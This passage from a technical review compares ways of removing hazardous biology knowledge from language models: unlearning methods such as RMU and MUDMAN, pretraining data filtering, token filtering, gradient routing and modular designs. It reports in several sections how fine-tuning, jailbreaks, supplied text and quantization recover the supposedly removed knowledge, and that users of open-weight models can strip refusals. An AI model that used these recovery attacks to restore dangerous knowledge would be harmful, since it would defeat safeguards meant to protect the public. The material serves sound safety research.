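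Deeb and Roger measured the recovery rate, which is the altered model's accuracy on the 157 facts after fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. They tried three unlearning methods: making the forgotten text less probable, training the model on wrong answers, and RMU. They repeated the test with historical dates, with MMLU subjects and with a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. When unlearning reduced accuracy on retained subjects by no more than 5 percent, every recovery rate was at least 88 percent.

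That figure slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60 percent on a test where guessing gives 25 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent means a score of about 53 percent. That is roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score, so the attack still recovers most of the knowledge. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that it badly damaged the model's general abilities, cutting accuracy on the retained subjects to 25 percent. Fine-tuning still brought back much of the supposedly forgotten material.

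Two checks support the result. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays for random names and ran the test on a model that had never trained on them. Its accuracy after fine-tuning never rose above 31.2 percent, so the procedure does not supply facts that a model lacks. In the second, they stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and then suppressed them by changing only the second half, so they knew the facts were still there. The suppression lowered accuracy to 35 percent, and the test restored it to 83 percent.

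The one exception came when Deeb and Roger taught Llama the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning in the normal way. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35 percent, which is close to guessing, but RMU still failed. They suggest that fine-tuning may change a model only superficially, so its effects are easy to reverse. They tested only one such set of facts. If they are right, however, teaching a model invented facts and then removing them will make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from pretraining, such as virology.

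Other tests from 2024 reached similar conclusions. *Eight Methods* and Deeb and Roger both trained the model on the forgotten subject, but *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) retrained models on harmless data, which undid the effects of both RMU and an older method called LLMU. Harmless text cannot teach a model hazardous facts, so the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. The paper also reports that simple changes to the prompts raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750 percent. A score can grow that much only if it starts below about 5.5 percent, so the figure partly reflects how far unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy.

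Łucki and colleagues recovered hazardous knowledge without retraining the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that they restored accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. They concluded that existing unlearning methods are about as robust as ordinary safety training, and that both mainly obscure knowledge. In July 2026, the survey still called their study the most comprehensive adversarial test of leading unlearning methods.

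*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares families of unlearning methods. It finds that methods that make hazardous text less probable are generally more robust to further training on the forgotten subject, while methods that scramble activations, such as RMU, are more robust to training on unrelated material. Robustness to unrelated training helps prevent accidental recovery, because most people who fine-tune a model do so for harmless reasons. It offers less protection against deliberate recovery, since an attacker can choose whichever kind of training works.

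The same benchmark tests quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. People routinely quantize models without intending to recover unlearned knowledge, but doing so could restore it, because unlearning often changes the weights only slightly and rounding may cancel small changes.

### Methods built to resist relearning

One response has been to train against the relearning attack. Sondej, Yang and colleagues ran hundreds of small experiments and found that almost every method made the model unlikely to produce the unwanted text, but relearning typically reversed this at once. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), they suggest that relearning works because ordinary unlearning may leave the relevant parts of the network dormant. Training cannot erase dormant parts because it adjusts only the parts that contribute to the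 output.

MUDMAN therefore makes a copy of the model and trains the copy to do well on the forbidden subject, which wakes the dormant parts up. It uses the copy to work out which changes to the weights would remove the knowledge, and applies them to the main model. An earlier method, TAR, also did this. MUDMAN's main addition is a rule that protects other abilities. For each weight, let g_u be the change that unlearning calls for and g_r the change that would improve performance on retained text. MUDMAN applies

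g = g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, and g = 0 otherwise.

MUDMAN skips any change that would damage knowledge the model should keep, whereas most other methods make the change and try to repair the damage later. It also rescales the changes so that unlearning does not slow down.

Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on three small models, with between 14 million and about one billion parameters, and on two subjects, Python programming and hazardous biology. They gave every method the same amount of relearning and report that MUDMAN did 40 percent better than TAR. In the biology experiments, they rejected any run that lowered the MMLU score by more than one percentage point. This is progress because it shows that a method can resist relearning better without losing more general ability.

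The result falls short of irreversible unlearning. The comparison used a fixed relearning budget, so it shows which method is better at that budget but not how much more training an attacker would need to defeat the best one. In the biology experiments, a model with no unlearning scored only 43.5 percent after the same relearning, which left a small range above guessing in which the methods could differ. Sondej and colleagues also simplified TAR by leaving out its opening stage. They tried to recover the knowledge only by fine-tuning, and they name Deeb and Roger's test as a way to determine whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or just makes it harder to reach.

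That test is useful because a method can slow one kind of retraining without removing any knowledge, and a more thorough attempt may then recover it. Deeb and Roger applied the test to a model treated with RepNoise, another method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, and recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

Unlearning methods have continued to improve in 2026, but the evidence about whether their effects last has not improved as much. Atil and colleagues propose a variant of RMU that compares only the directions of activations, not their size, and adjusts α during training. It beat RMU on three of their four models. On the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, the combined score fell to zero, which under their formula happens when general ability drops to the level of guessing. They compared the methods using WMDP and MMLU scores, but Deeb and Roger showed in 2024 that a model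 can do badly on the WMDP questions while nearly all of the information is still in its weights.

### What the tests can and cannot settle

Recovery tests are much better at showing that unlearning has failed than that it has worked. If a model regains facts that were absent from the fine-tuning data, those facts were in the weights, but they may also be there if it doesn't regain them, because the right recovery method may not have been found. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss knowledge if the unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also needs independent facts, so it cannot show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, where each part helps with the rest. Much of a model's usefulness to someone building a weapon may come from skills of this kind, such as diagnosing why an experiment failed.

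The tests can also mislead in the other direction. A test that trains the model on the forgotten subject, like the Harry Potter experiment, measures how hard the knowledge is to recover but gives little evidence of whether the unlearning removed anything.

Triantafillou and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to researchers using "unlearning" for different goals. A method designed to remove the influence of particular documents will fail a test of whether the model has lost a whole subject, even if the method works perfectly. A model retrained without those documents can still answer some questions about them, so a correct answer after unlearning is no sign that such a method failed. This defence is weaker for dangerous knowledge, where the goal is to remove the subject. It also can't explain Deeb and Roger's results, because they chose facts that no model could guess.

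Multiple-choice questions can also distort results. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* argues that they can hide damage to a model's general abilities, because a model may still pick the right letter after losing the ability to write a good answer. They also fail to measure how well a method works if it trains the model to refuse. Bogen and colleagues object that WMDP's format doesn't test whether a model can reason from a partial answer supplied by the user. Low scores on the benchmark may therefore make an unlearned model seem less helpful than it would be to someone who already has a recipe and needs only one missing step explained.

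Newer evaluations are designed to be harder to pass. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tests RMU and four other methods on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. It scores each model by its highest accuracy under a varied set of jailbreaks, so a method that resists only the weaker ones does not score well. It also adds questions near the boundary of the forget domain, where unlearning is most likely to remove knowledge the model should have kept. This is a sensible way to judge a hosted model, but jailbreaks alone cannot show what an attacker could do with the weights.

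Most of these experiments lack the comparison that the formal standard calls for, with a model that never trained on the material. Deeb and Roger could make that comparison for their invented birthdays, because a model that hasn't trained on them has no knowledge of them. For virology, it requires a model pretrained without virology text, and researchers have since built such models by filtering the training data.

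## Experiments with language models trained on filtered text

The most direct way to measure the effect of removing virology from a model's training text is to train two versions from random weights, one on all the text and one on the text without virology. If both versions have the same design and are trained on the same amount of text, any difference in their knowledge of viruses comes from the change in the text or from chance. This is the cleanest test of omission because the filtered version is the retrained model that the definition of unlearning uses as its standard, and its weights cannot contain hidden facts from documents left out of its training.

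The comparison is still imperfect because researchers have to replace the removed documents with other text, so the filtered model is trained on some text that its twin is not. Filters also miss some of what they should remove and delete some harmless material. Such an experiment therefore tests a particular filter, and a disappointing result may only mean that the filter was poor.

Training language models on filtered text is also expensive. O'Brien and colleagues needed about five days on 128 high-end processors to train one model, and paid for all their training runs through a computing contract worth $476,000.

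### A word list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half a mix of instruction-following examples, encyclopedia articles and academic papers. This final stage contained more science than usual, so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for filtering to make a visible difference.

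The first of the filter's two stages is a simple text search that flags any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. To build the list, the researchers had a language model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 of the hazardous biology papers that come with WMDP, then dropped terms that were also common in general biology. The search takes very little compute and clears 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents without further checks. In tests, it caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless.

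The second stage deals with those false alarms. A classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, checks everything the list has flagged and releases whatever it classifies as harmless.

The "strong" filter skips the classifier and deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.42 percent of documents from pretraining and 9.36 percent from the final stage of training. The "weak" filter works the same way in pretraining but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96 percent. Running both the flagging step and the classifier on all the text would have added 0.83 percent to the computation needed to train a model, including building the filter.

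### Results on questions that are hard to guess

Always choosing the longest answer earns a fair score on WMDP's biology questions, so a filtered model could do quite well on them without knowing much biology. To find the questions that can be guessed from the answer choices, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the four choices without the question. Each model picked the right answer at least half the time. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three got right, leaving 868.

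They built a second test of 1,076 questions. For each question, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. Because the model never gets the answers together, it is harder for it to succeed by comparing them.

The table shows percent accuracy. Guessing gives 25 percent on the first three tests.

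| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

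When the model had to judge each answer separately, filtering reduced its accuracy to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, the strongly filtered model kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that remaining advantage may come from general biology knowledge, and some from skill at eliminating wrong answers, which the cleaning reduced but probably did not remove.

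The general scores hardly changed, apart from the weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA. LAMBADA has nothing to do with biology, so the gain probably came from chance or from the text that replaced the deleted documents. If so, the strong filter's 1.7-point loss on MMLU could have the same explanation.

The filter could also have lowered scores by deleting exam-style text, leaving the model unused to multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models nearly 99,000 extra examples in that format. Both improved by about two points on the biology questions, but the gap between them remained, so the filtered model seems to know less.

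More seriously, the filter suited the test unusually well, because its word list came from a collection that includes papers used to write some of the test's questions. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of a less well-documented hazard may have no such collection.

### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous biology papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, repeating the attack four times. The longest comparable attack they found in earlier research ran for 3,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still performed much worse than the unfiltered model did without any fine-tuning. Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model, stopped working after less than a tenth as much training.

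This was a demanding test because the attackers' text included papers on which some of the exam questions were based. These filtered models failed to catch up even when the fine-tuning data covered the subject, whereas Deeb and Roger's unlearned models recovered facts that were missing from their fine-tuning data.

The contrast was even clearer with fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biology scores. Harmless text can only restore knowledge that is already in a model's weights, and the filtered models seem to have had little such knowledge.

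Circuit breaking produced lower scores than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, and it held up better when a prompt included 16 sample questions with their answers. An attack on the models' internal activity raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but failed when they had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models to guess better. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did best across the attacks.

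The researchers also tried teaching a filtered model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the final stage of training. This slowed relearning slightly on the multiple-choice test, but often raised the model's score on other tests. The researchers suggest that text resembling biology, even when it is wrong, may familiarise a model with the subject's vocabulary and help it guess.

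In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that the computing for one of these attacks costs about $50. The harder part may be obtaining good text on a subject that is actually dangerous.

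### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models can use the missing information when someone supplies it. They had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and anyone could answer with the abstract, but that a non-expert would find hard without it. The models answered the questions twice, once without the abstract ("closed-book") and once with it in the prompt.

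When given the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had removed facts about biology, but the models could still understand text about it. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstract, even though it contained the answer. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined the two attacks, fine-tuning the models on the papers and supplying the abstract.

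The test shows that filtering alone cannot stop a model from passing on what it has just read. However, the questions were easy by design, and finding an answer in a paragraph takes much less skill than planning an experiment from several papers, so a filtered model with a search tool may still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one.

In 2025 the researchers thought this weakness mattered less than it might seem, because a person who can search for a paper can also read it without the model's help. The study's lead author, O'Brien, changed position in autumn 2026, writing that this argument was based too much on the chatbots of the time (O'Brien 2026). O'Brien knows how to code, yet still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an agent that finds a paper and acts on it could help an attacker far more than the paper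 alone would.

O'Brien now worries that the original paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering, which is not enough by itself to make an open-weight model safe. A robust safeguard would also have to stop the model from reasoning about the subject when someone supplies text about it, and O'Brien thinks this needs new science. The paper's measurements are still valid, but they show only that filtering prevents a model from learning a subject in pretraining. An attacker who can supply the text may not need the model to have learned the subject.

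### Anthropic's version of the experiment

Anthropic ran its own paired comparison on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document in the training text for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents.

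Much of the work went into choosing a classifier. The researchers had no labelled documents to test candidates on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some by answering harmless science questions and questions from WMDP. They graded each classifier with an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the classifier catches most of the harmful documents and raises few false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole collection. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94, so they used that.

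Chen and colleagues also had Claude check what the small model had flagged. This should have made the filter more accurate, but the model trained on the resulting text did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suggest this happened because real web documents differ from the artificial ones they had used to grade the classifiers. A good score on sample documents therefore doesn't guarantee a good filter, and the only sure way to test a filter is to train a model on the text it lets through.

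With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 percent reduction, because they measure from the 25 percent that guessing would give:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33.

The same calculation gives a reduction of about 42 percent for O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter on their multiple-choice questions. The two results are closer than they appear from the raw scores, although the questions and models differed. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored not far above guessing, so a filter had little knowledge to remove.

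Scores for prose, computer code, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and do not report how much text they removed, so other researchers cannot easily check the result or compare it with other experiments. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge, which they left to future work.

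### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both filters are crude because they keep or delete whole documents. For example, an article about growing vegetables without soil may mention *E. coli* in one sentence. Deleting the article discards a lot of harmless text, but keeping it leaves a little medical information in the training data.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives a reason to worry about such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short French phrases in some of those documents.

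Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a proxy domain because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, and medicine has good tests that smaller models can attempt. They treated biology as the closest subject that the models should keep. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Only about 23 percent of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18 percent of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were about medicine.

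A token classifier has to use context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to malicious software. Rathi and Radford got their first labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can describe. They collected 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them, so that whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" would count as medical, not only isolated keywords. They then trained a small classifier that needed little compute on these labels and ran it over the training text.

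The experiments tested two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. In masking, the model still reads the tokens as context but is not trained to predict them, so it might still learn something about medicine from them. In removal, a blank marker replaces the tokens so that the model never sees them, but this breaks up sentences.

To compare token and document filters fairly, the researchers trained 521-million-parameter models with between 3 and 50 percent of tokens filtered out. When the two methods reduced a model's knowledge of medicine equally, token filtering consistently reduced its knowledge of biology less.

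The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, based on Indian entrance tests and the American licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities. When the researchers turned the models into chatbots and asked them common health questions, the token-filtered models' answers were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying and social media, and another explained the difference between a cold and Covid in terms of outdoor temperature.

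These answers show that the models lacked medical knowledge and that such a model may not detect the gap. MYCIN at least alerted its users when it did not recognise a bacterium. A filtered language model still produces an answer, and someone with a real medical question could be harmed by believing it.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The headline result in Rathi and Radford is that token removal caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine for the largest model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The measure is based on loss, which is the average of

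−log P(next token)

over a body of text. A lower loss means that the model predicts the text better.

Suppose a filtered model, trained with an amount of computing C, reaches a loss L on medical papers. The researchers use the results of their unfiltered models to estimate how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, and divide:

slowdown = C / C_unfiltered(L).

A slowdown of 7,000 therefore means that an unfiltered model could predict medical papers equally well after 1/7,000 of the training.

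After document filtering, the model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million, and after token removal it was about as good as one with only 22 million. The amount of training text in these experiments grew in proportion to model size, so computing grew roughly with the square of model size. A model with 22 million parameters would be smaller than any in the main series, so the figure of 7,000 seems to rely on extending a trend line beyond the models compared. It is better read as "thousands" than as a precise measurement.

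The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. As models get larger, filtered ones improve at medicine more slowly than unfiltered ones, so the gap between them widens.

The 7,000-fold slowdown applies to a model that never receives the medical text. An attacker would supply that text, so restoring the missing knowledge would not necessarily take 7,000 times as much computing.

### How quickly filtered models relearn medicine

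Rathi and Radford measured recovery separately, by fine-tuning their models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They did the same with an unfiltered model treated with RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing token masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

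Filtering thus beat unlearning, though document filtering did so only by a small margin. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to overcome any of the safeguards. This amount fell most steeply for RMU, so filtering's lead grew with model size even though filtering itself became less resistant by this measure.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) independently repeated much of this set-up in *DETER*, with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. At the largest size, undoing document filtering took about 100,000 tokens of medical papers and undoing token removal took about 230,000, which confirms that token filtering is harder to undo. Token removal also damaged knowledge of biology more than document filtering did, although it removed far more medical knowledge. Adding RMU to document filtering raised the number of tokens needed only to about 150,000. The number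 for document filtering alone did not grow with model size and was slightly higher, at 130,000, for the smallest model.

Glarou and Jaggi's figure of a hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had not caught up after 305 million tokens. The subjects, filters and model sizes all differed, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a filtered model predicted medical papers as well as its unfiltered twin. A model can get much better at that by learning the papers' style, stock phrases and vocabulary, and a few dozen papers may be enough. Answering expert questions requires particular facts, and a text the length of a novel cannot contain many of them. A filtered model may therefore match its twin's loss long before it knows as much medicine, so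 Glarou and Jaggi's token counts probably underestimate how much text full recovery takes.

### Imperfect labels and late filtering

Token filtering depends on accurate labels, and real labels contain mistakes. Even the best classifier in Rathi and Radford disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on about 11 percent of tokens. To test the effect of mistakes, the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels before training. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but once there were many errors, adding more did comparatively little extra harm.

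Rathi and Radford argue that a developer with a poor classifier could compensate by removing more text. The filter would catch nearly all the medical text along with much harmless text, and a large enough model could learn the harmless subjects from what is left. They tried heavier filtering only with their best classifier, so they did not show that it compensates for a poor one. With enough computing power, heavier filtering brought models closer to the goal of being bad at medicine and good at other subjects, but the more text the researchers removed, the worse the models became at everything. Heavier filtering therefore suits a developer with plenty of spare text and computing power.

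Token classifiers also worked better than document classifiers with weak supervision. A larger token classifier trained on a tiny model's labels became more accurate than the tiny model, while a larger document classifier became less accurate than the one that had provided its labels. This could be important for dangerous subjects, where reliable labels may be scarce.

Filtering is also less effective when it starts later in training, though some developers might prefer this because there is much less text to filter. When Rathi and Radford began masking medical tokens 40 percent of the way through training, filtering became about ten times less effective. By then the model had already learned a good deal of medicine, and leaving medical text out of the remaining training did not remove it.

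### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A filtered model may invent answers about the missing subject, so its developer will probably want it to decline such questions. This might be harder for a model that has never learned what the subject is. Earlier studies suggested this difficulty, since models that saw less toxic language in training were worse at recognising it.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest chatbots to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with token masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

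The researchers' explanation is that a model trained without medical tokens only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easy, while toxic language is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary words offensively. They tested this by training small probes to identify the subject of a text from the models' internal activity. The filtered models distinguished medicine from other subjects about as well as the unfiltered model did, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

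A developer could therefore teach a token-filtered model to refuse all questions about the missing subject, but would struggle to set different rules for different parts of it. Users of an open-weight model could also remove these refusals as easily as any others. The refusals mainly protect honest users from false answers, and a dishonest user who removes them is still limited by the model's missing knowledge.

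### Larger models and harder tests

The largest models of known size in these three studies have 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* is the closest thing to a check across a wider range of sizes. It reports work with the company AE Studio on a method that confines knowledge to removable parts of a model, and compares that method with data filtering. The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The new method matched filtering at every size, and the gap between models with and without the restricted knowledge widened with model size. This agrees with Rathi and Radford's trend, but Anthropic too measured only how well the models predicted text.

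The trend may extend beyond human language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that, when models were trained on protein sequences, leaving out viral proteins also affected larger models more. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, though the larger models needed more computation to recover it.

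The trend may not continue indefinitely. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few documents that slip past the filter could teach them what a small model would miss. Rathi and Radford themselves raise the possibility of a "U-shaped" curve, in which filtering works better up to some model size and then worse. Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether larger models need more extensive filtering and how well models can infer dangerous knowledge from harmless training data. Filtering out dangerous documents would not prevent such inference. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while but not to hold up as models become more capable.

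The experiments share other limits. All three removed text about a dangerous or sensitive subject but measured the effect with proxies, either medicine or WMDP's deliberately tame questions. Most of the measurements were multiple-choice scores or losses on a body of text. O'Brien and colleagues did not turn their models into assistants, so the models could not hold a proper conversation or carry out a task over many steps. A test closer to the real concern would give one group of people a filtered model and another an unfiltered one, each along with a search tool, and compare how far each group got with a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure.

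## Experiments that confine or suppress knowledge during training

Filtering depends on accurate labels, because a model can learn from every document the filter misses. With filtering, a company that wanted one version with virology for vaccine researchers and another without it for everyone else would also have to train two models. Several research groups have therefore kept the sensitive text and changed how the model learns from it. Most of them confine the resulting knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. One group instead uses the text to make the model worse at the subject.

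### Choosing which weights an example may change

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. The size and direction of each change depend on a gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradients by numbers that depend on the example. In the simplest version, an example x changes a weight w by

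Δw = −η · m(w, x) · ∂L(x)/∂w,

where L(x) is the model's error on x, η is the size of the training step, and m(w, x) is 1 if x may change w and 0 if it may not. The developer sets these numbers so that text about a dangerous subject changes only one chosen part of the network, and deletes that part after training.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove what the model learned from stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons to some layers, directed what the model learned from selected words in the forest stories to those neurons, and deleted them after training. A very short round of fine-tuning on the other stories then repaired some of the damage. When every forest story was labelled, filtering resisted relearning best. When some labels were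 missing, gradient routing beat filtering, even after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 64 forest stories. However, gradient routing made the model worse at the stories it was meant to keep, and more so as they routed more text.

They also tried it on a model with 700 million parameters, routing just 20 word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the chosen neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web pages more than its predictions of hazardous biology papers. After fine-tuning on web pages and then on two of the hazardous papers, the model's loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous papers, but only 0.03 above it on web pages. So the method had confined some knowledge of virology, although fine-tuning on two papers is a very weak attack for recovering it.

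### Why missing labels do less harm

Cloud and colleagues use an effect they call absorption to explain how routing could beat filtering, even though both depend on the same labels. The labelled examples first build up useful features, such as a representation of viruses, in the removable part of the network. When the model later trains on an unlabelled document about viruses, those features already help it predict the text. This makes the error smaller, so training does less to build the same features elsewhere. Deleting the removable part therefore also deletes some of what the model would otherwise have learned from the unlabelled document.

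In one of their experiments, the effect of routing spread to related words. They trained a model while routing only the word "California" to one of the many numbers that its layers pass to one another. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

Absorption requires the removable part to be active while the model trains on unlabelled text. It did not appear with DEMix, an older design that gives each subject its own module and uses only one module at a time. DEMix sent unlabelled forest stories to the module for ordinary stories, so that module also learned about forests.

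*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter version, selective gradient masking, which sorts the training text into three groups.

| Text | Removable weights while the model reads | Weights the text may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the forget domain | On | Removable weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | On | All weights |
| Labelled as harmless | Off | All other weights |

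During training, the developer switches off the removable weights for some harmless text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero.

To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. The amount of Spanish that leaked into the permanent weights was therefore

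965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7 percent.

With filtering, the figure would be 100 percent by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although all these models are tiny.

The researchers then checked whether absorption was the cause. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the removable weights much more than English text did, but it also changed the permanent weights nearly as much as English did. Since little Spanish remained after deletion, the size of the changes cannot fully explain the result, and the researchers suggest that their direction matters too.

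### A test with real labelling mistakes

Labels left off at random are an easier test of these methods than a real classifier's mistakes. If half the virology papers lack labels at random, the other half still covers every branch of virology, while a real classifier may miss one branch almost entirely. Shilov and colleagues came closer to real conditions by training a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removing biology, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Many articles on other subjects also contain some biology.

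One experiment compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. In the neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. Masking also reduced general ability, and the masked model needed about 5 percent more computing to predict non-scientific articles as well as an ordinary model.

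Masking made the knowledge only slightly harder to restore than the weak filter did. Fine-tuning each model until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either masking or the strict filter. Even masking's small lead over the weak filter may not reflect better removal. When the researchers stopped training a weakly filtered model early, so that its general ability matched the masked model's, the two relearned biology at a similar rate in the later stages. The main benefit of masking is therefore that it is as durable as a strict filter but discards less of the neighbouring subjects.

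### One model with several removable modules

The "off switch" that Anthropic described comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds several small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. If E₁ is the core of the layer and E₂ to E₅ are modules for four subjects, the layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m₅E₅(h_in),

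where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 2⁴, or 16, possible combinations, so a company could give virologists one and security researchers another from the same trained model.

When the model trains on virology text, it uses both the core and the virology module, and the module always learns from the text. In the main experiments, the core also learned from about half of this text, so GRAM does not fully keep virology out of the permanent weights. Letting the core learn from more of it improves the model in its permitted subjects, because biology and virology overlap considerably, but more virology knowledge then remains after the developer removes the module.

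Roland and colleagues measure what is left with a "compute ratio", roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown:

ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / its full training.

A ratio of 0.6 in virology means that an ordinary model would have predicted virology papers equally well 60 percent of the way through its training. It does not necessarily mean that much knowledge of virology remains, because much of a small model's skill at predicting virology papers is general skill at predicting English and scientific prose, which even perfect filtering leaves in place.

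The main comparison used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM roughly matched filtering on the core text, the permitted subjects and the removed ones. It needed one training run, whereas filtering needed five to produce four models each trained on one of the subjects and a fifth trained on none of them.

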